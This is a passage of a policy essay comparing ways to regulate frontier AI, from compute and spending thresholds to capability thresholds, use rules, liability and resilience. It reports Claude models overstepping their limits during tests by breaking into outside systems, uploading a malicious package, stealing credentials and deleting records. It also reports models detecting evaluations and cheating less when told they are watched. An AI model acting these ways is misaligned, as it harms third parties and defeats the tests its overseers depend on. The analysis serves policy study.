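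Models can be improved after pre-training, but two considerations limit how much this weakens training compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that some of these improvements work better on larger models, so the models with the most training compute may remain the most capable. Barnett adds that if a model needs a great deal of inference to reach a dangerous level of capability, it may be able to do so only on large clusters that regulators could watch. Neither point helps if little extra inference is needed.

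Even the definition of training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count operations twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to include operations spent on an experimental technique that made no difference. If a model keeps learning after release, its training has no clear end. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another, and developers near the threshold would have a reason to choose the counting method that favours them most.

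Together, this evidence shows that capable models can fall below a compute threshold, which is the most serious way for a filter to fail. The EU's power to designate smaller models is a partial remedy, provided that officials learn about those models in some other way. California's legislature acknowledged the gap in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks and may require further legislation.

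### Whether the threshold should move down or up

A fixed threshold catches more models every year. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP. By April 2025, there were two such models available to the public and about 30 above 10^25, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25. That would be about 40 times the April 2025 count at the higher threshold and more than five times at the lower one.

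Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years, then divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their 90% ranges are wide, at 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25. These totals aren't a direct count of regulated models, because some models will never reach the European or American market, while companies that modify existing models could add to the number covered.

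A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model could fall out of scope merely because someone else had trained one with more compute.

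The main reason to lower a threshold is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. Heim and Koessler also suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower from the start, to allow for future improvements after pre-training. They cite estimates that existing techniques of this kind can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

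But regulators might also have reasons to raise the threshold. Evaluations may show that the models it covers are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. Cheaper chips and better methods also bring more start-ups and universities over a fixed threshold, which makes compliance and supervision more expensive. Heim and Koessler note that cheaper chips, unlike better methods, don't make a model trained with a given amount of compute more dangerous. So a regulator who raises the threshold only because more developers can afford to cross it accepts more risk in return for a smaller burden.

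Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger. If the danger is unfamiliar abilities in the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act this way, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the danger is a fixed ability, the threshold has to keep falling, until it covers more developers than anyone can supervise.

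### Other ways to decide who is covered

Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of trigger:

| What the trigger measures | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Important AI developers can be small, and large firms in other industries may be doing little AI work |
| The cost of development | Training compute | It ignores how people distribute and use the model |
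| The model | Score on a test of cyberattack skills | Results come only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Figures come only after release, and developers of open models may not have them |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger that fits the purpose of the rule. A law against misuse would ideally depend on what models can do, and a law concerned with widespread disruption would depend on how many people use them. They advise against using training compute alone and conclude that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as a first filter. Heim and Koessler take a similar position but are more enthusiastic about using compute this way.

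The two studies disagree about verification. Heim and Koessler consider compute easier for outsiders to check, because cloud companies can see how much a customer has used. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to repeat a capability evaluation, whereas checking compute requires monitoring the developer's machines. For now, the advantage Heim and Koessler describe depends on cloud companies' cooperation, and it largely disappears when a developer owns its data centres.

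Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies to regulate rather than which models. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare this with American financial regulation, which often applies to a whole institution because its products change quickly and their safety depends on how the institution is run. A rule about individual models could miss cases where an AI company lets a valuable training method leak, fails to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combines two models that are dangerous only together.

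Some proponents of a spending trigger argue against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. If discovering such a capability brought a company under regulation, the company would have a reason not to look for it. A spending trigger avoids that problem, and no one has to decide how many computing operations to attribute to each model. It would also count money spent on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed experiments.

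Spending is still an input, and it is less closely tied to harm than training compute because it also pays for salaries and for research that never produces a model. Ball's earlier objection applies too, since companies may try to reduce or reclassify their research spending, though those racing to build the best model are likely to put any savings into more research. A spending trigger would also miss a small developer that produced a dangerous model cheaply. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small entities can build influential and potentially risky models. They are warning about general measures of company size, such as headcount. A test based on AI spending at least excludes large firms that do little AI work. California and New York use total revenue, which doesn't separate AI work from a company's other business, but only to decide which developers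 of models trained with more than 10^26 operations take on the heavier duties.

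## Regulating capabilities, uses and harms instead

Regulators can use a count of operations or dollars to decide which developers to watch, but not to determine whether those developers' models are dangerous. Output controls target things more directly related to the danger, starting with a model's capabilities.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do and the precautions its developer should take once the model can do it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built its Responsible Scaling Policy around such thresholds in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as an if-then commitment, in which the developer must introduce stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability.

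Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include protecting the model's weights from theft and using classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

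The developer tests each new model and judges which descriptions it fits. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted users have direct access to it.

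The main advantage of regulating capabilities is that developers get credit for their safeguards. A capability threshold lets a developer continue if its safeguards are good enough, much as an emissions limit lets a power plant keep burning coal if it installs a good enough scrubber. A compute cap would treat a model the same with or without safeguards.

But a company can rewrite thresholds it sets for itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. The company reasons that if careful developers paused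 while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The California and New York laws that require safety frameworks still let developers choose the thresholds.

### What capability tests can miss

Anthropic found its capability thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model that knows the answers may still be little help to someone in a laboratory.

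Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that difference directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading language models of the time, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

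The models may still have helped. So few people finished that a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. It also did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the internet group. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range included the possibility of no benefit. Participants had the most trouble with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

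The trial suggests that a high score on a biology test can overstate what a novice would achieve with the model. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic points out that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Regulators must therefore choose between quick tests that reveal little about practical use and slow tests of models that developers have already surpassed.

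A test can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. Anthropic linked such signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

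A small outside experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change a lot when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing only reduced its rate from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

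Both findings concern a model's behaviour rather than its abilities. But a model that recognises tests might also conceal a skill, and Anthropic warns in its current policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A concealed skill would be a worse problem than an ambiguous result, because the developer would have no reason to take extra precautions.

### Rules on use

Even a perfect capability test could not predict everything people will do with a model. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying a system in advance would mean anticipating every tool it might use, including ones that do not exist yet. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) call general-purpose AI a poor regulatory target, because people can adapt one model to so many purposes that rules for the model may miss where the risk arises. *Before we can regulate AI, we need to know its boundaries*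 (West Hawaii Today, 2024) points out that specific harmful uses, such as deepfakes, are easier to measure and penalise.

Besides its compute threshold, the EU AI Act has rules that depend on what an AI system is used for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. It classes others as high-risk, including credit scoring and screening job applicants. Companies that supply high-risk systems must document them, control their risks and design them so that people can supervise them. The same language model could therefore be subject to these duties when it ranks job applicants but not when it suggests recipes. Chisholm reports in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* that the EU is delaying parts of the Act.

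Some critics would regulate only the use of AI. Perault (2025) made this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has a financial interest in the question because it invests in AI companies. Perault argues that no single law governs how people build computers or hammers, but the law punishes anyone who commits a crime with one. Perault also argues that duties on developers fall hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford large teams of lawyers, and do little for victims, because fraud and discrimination are already illegal with or without AI. Perault thinks prosecutors may need technical training more than new laws.

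The case for regulating uses and harms is persuasive for familiar kinds of wrongdoing. An official who suspects a bank of discriminating can examine its lending decisions without knowing how anyone trained the model. The case is less persuasive for catastrophic misuse, as Sastry and colleagues argued about deployment rules. One more law is unlikely to deter someone willing to release a pathogen, and a pathogen, unlike an ordinary tool such as a hammer, could kill thousands of people at once.

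Rules on use can also reach further than their supporters expect, because only a few companies train frontier models but almost any bank, employer or hospital might use one. Ball discusses this objection in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* but rejects it. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) accepts that breadth, treating the risks in every industry that uses AI as no less important to manage than those of frontier models. Howell doesn't expect developers to manage the industry risks alone.

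### Harm during testing

Rules on use also poorly suit harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The model was prompted to retrieve a secret from another machine and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

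Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. It also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

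Anthropic reported that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. In a similar incident at OpenAI, models under test got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, conclude from the summer's incidents that the law must cover development and testing, because the problem arose before any outsider had access to the models. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, wrote after Anthropic's report but still favour guardrails on use and consequences, because they think hard guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible.

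Legislators could define "use" to include a developer's own tests, but that would amount to regulating development. The incidents also show that capability evaluations can be dangerous, since the models did the damage during the tests. A law that made such tests compulsory would also have to require safe containment. Government testers face the same danger. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. In that test, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

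### Liability for harm

Liability applies after harm occurs, and it lets a developer decide which precautions are worthwhile without waiting for a regulator to prescribe them. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

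A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how limited assets and a low chance of being sued weaken the incentive to take care. If a firm causes harm *h*, has assets *y* and faces a lawsuit with probability *q*, it expects to pay

*q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Suppose an AI model causes $1 trillion of harm, its developer has $100 billion in assets, and there is a 50% chance of a lawsuit. The developer expects to pay $50 billion, or 5% of the harm.

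Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would cut the probability of this disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected harm would fall by 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the safeguard is well worth its cost. But the developer's expected payment would fall by only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so liability alone would not give it enough reason to buy the safeguard.

A regulator could require the safeguard, but in Shavell's model the regulator cannot tell which firms are riskiest. It sets one standard to suit the average firm, so safer firms spend too much on precautions and more dangerous firms spend too little. Shavell found that using regulation and liability together is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower standard, which costs the safer firms less, while the threat of liability makes the riskier firms do more than the standard requires. But if firms are very unlikely to be sued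 or have very few assets, liability adds nothing to regulation. That may well be true for a developer that expects to pay only 5% of the cost of a catastrophe.

For AI, Shavell's four factors do not consistently favour either liability or regulation. Developers usually know more about their models than a regulator does, which favours liability. That advantage shrinks when developers' tests miss serious problems, and a government may know more about potential attackers. The largest developers could pay for most ordinary injuries but not for a trillion-dollar disaster, and a start-up or someone running a downloaded model could pay far less.

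Victims may also struggle to find out whom to sue. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never learn which model the fraudster used. Even a developer with full records can overlook an incident. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the four break-ins. It found the remaining one, from January, only after a further search.

Supervising a few frontier developers costs much less than inspecting every business that uses AI, while courts have to act only when someone brings a case. Liability therefore suits ordinary harms by identifiable companies better than it suits catastrophes. Shavell similarly argued that liability can mostly handle typical accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. Legislators could make liability more effective by requiring insurance, so that more money is available to victims, or logs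 that help victims trace the cause of the harm.

### Leicht's objections to regulating outcomes

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht raises three objections to regulating AI by its outcomes. The first is that such rules offer no good way to weigh benefits against harms. The general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also make it useful to criminals, but a court awarding damages for a crime does not deduct the benefit to pupils. Developers have some reason to consider the benefits because they earn money from them. The objection is stronger where the benefits go to people who don't pay, as they often do with research.

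Leicht also argues that autonomous agents make it hard to assign responsibility. An agent may act for many people at once or on vague instructions, and its developer cannot predict exactly what it will do. Making the developer pay for any harm the agent causes encourages care only if care can reduce the risk. Care could have reduced it in the four Anthropic incidents, because the company could have kept the test machines off the internet without predicting the attacks. Agents that need internet access will be harder to contain.

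Finally, some harms build up across many products. Leicht's example is the possible link between smartphones, social media and teenagers' poor mental health. If the link is real, no single phone or app caused the damage, so approving or rejecting products one at a time would not have prevented it. AI companions and advisers could affect society in a similar way.

Leicht proposes regulating "inputs" instead, which for Leicht include the companies that build AI as well as chips and data. But rules for those companies can include duties about outputs, such as reporting incidents. It is also unclear how input rules would solve cumulative harm, since a limit on computing power would not have revealed what social media was doing to teenagers. Leicht accepts that this approach would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that tighter rules on outcomes might have prevented.

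### Societal resilience

Governments can also make society better able to withstand harmful uses of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond making models behave well or limiting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and argue it must become central.

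Resilience reduces the damage that a given misuse can do, so it works near the end of Keohane's chain. It is neither an input control nor an output control, because it doesn't restrict AI. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* prioritizes biosecurity measures that work against many pathogens. Such measures would help whether an attacker used a frontier model, a small model below every compute threshold or no AI at all.

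But defences take time and money to build, and no single company is responsible for them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, although they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Governments would also need to know where their defences are weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI risks and how well it could cope and adapt. With that information, a regulator could require stricter safeguards for the same model in a country with poor disease surveillance than in one that would detect an outbreak quickly.
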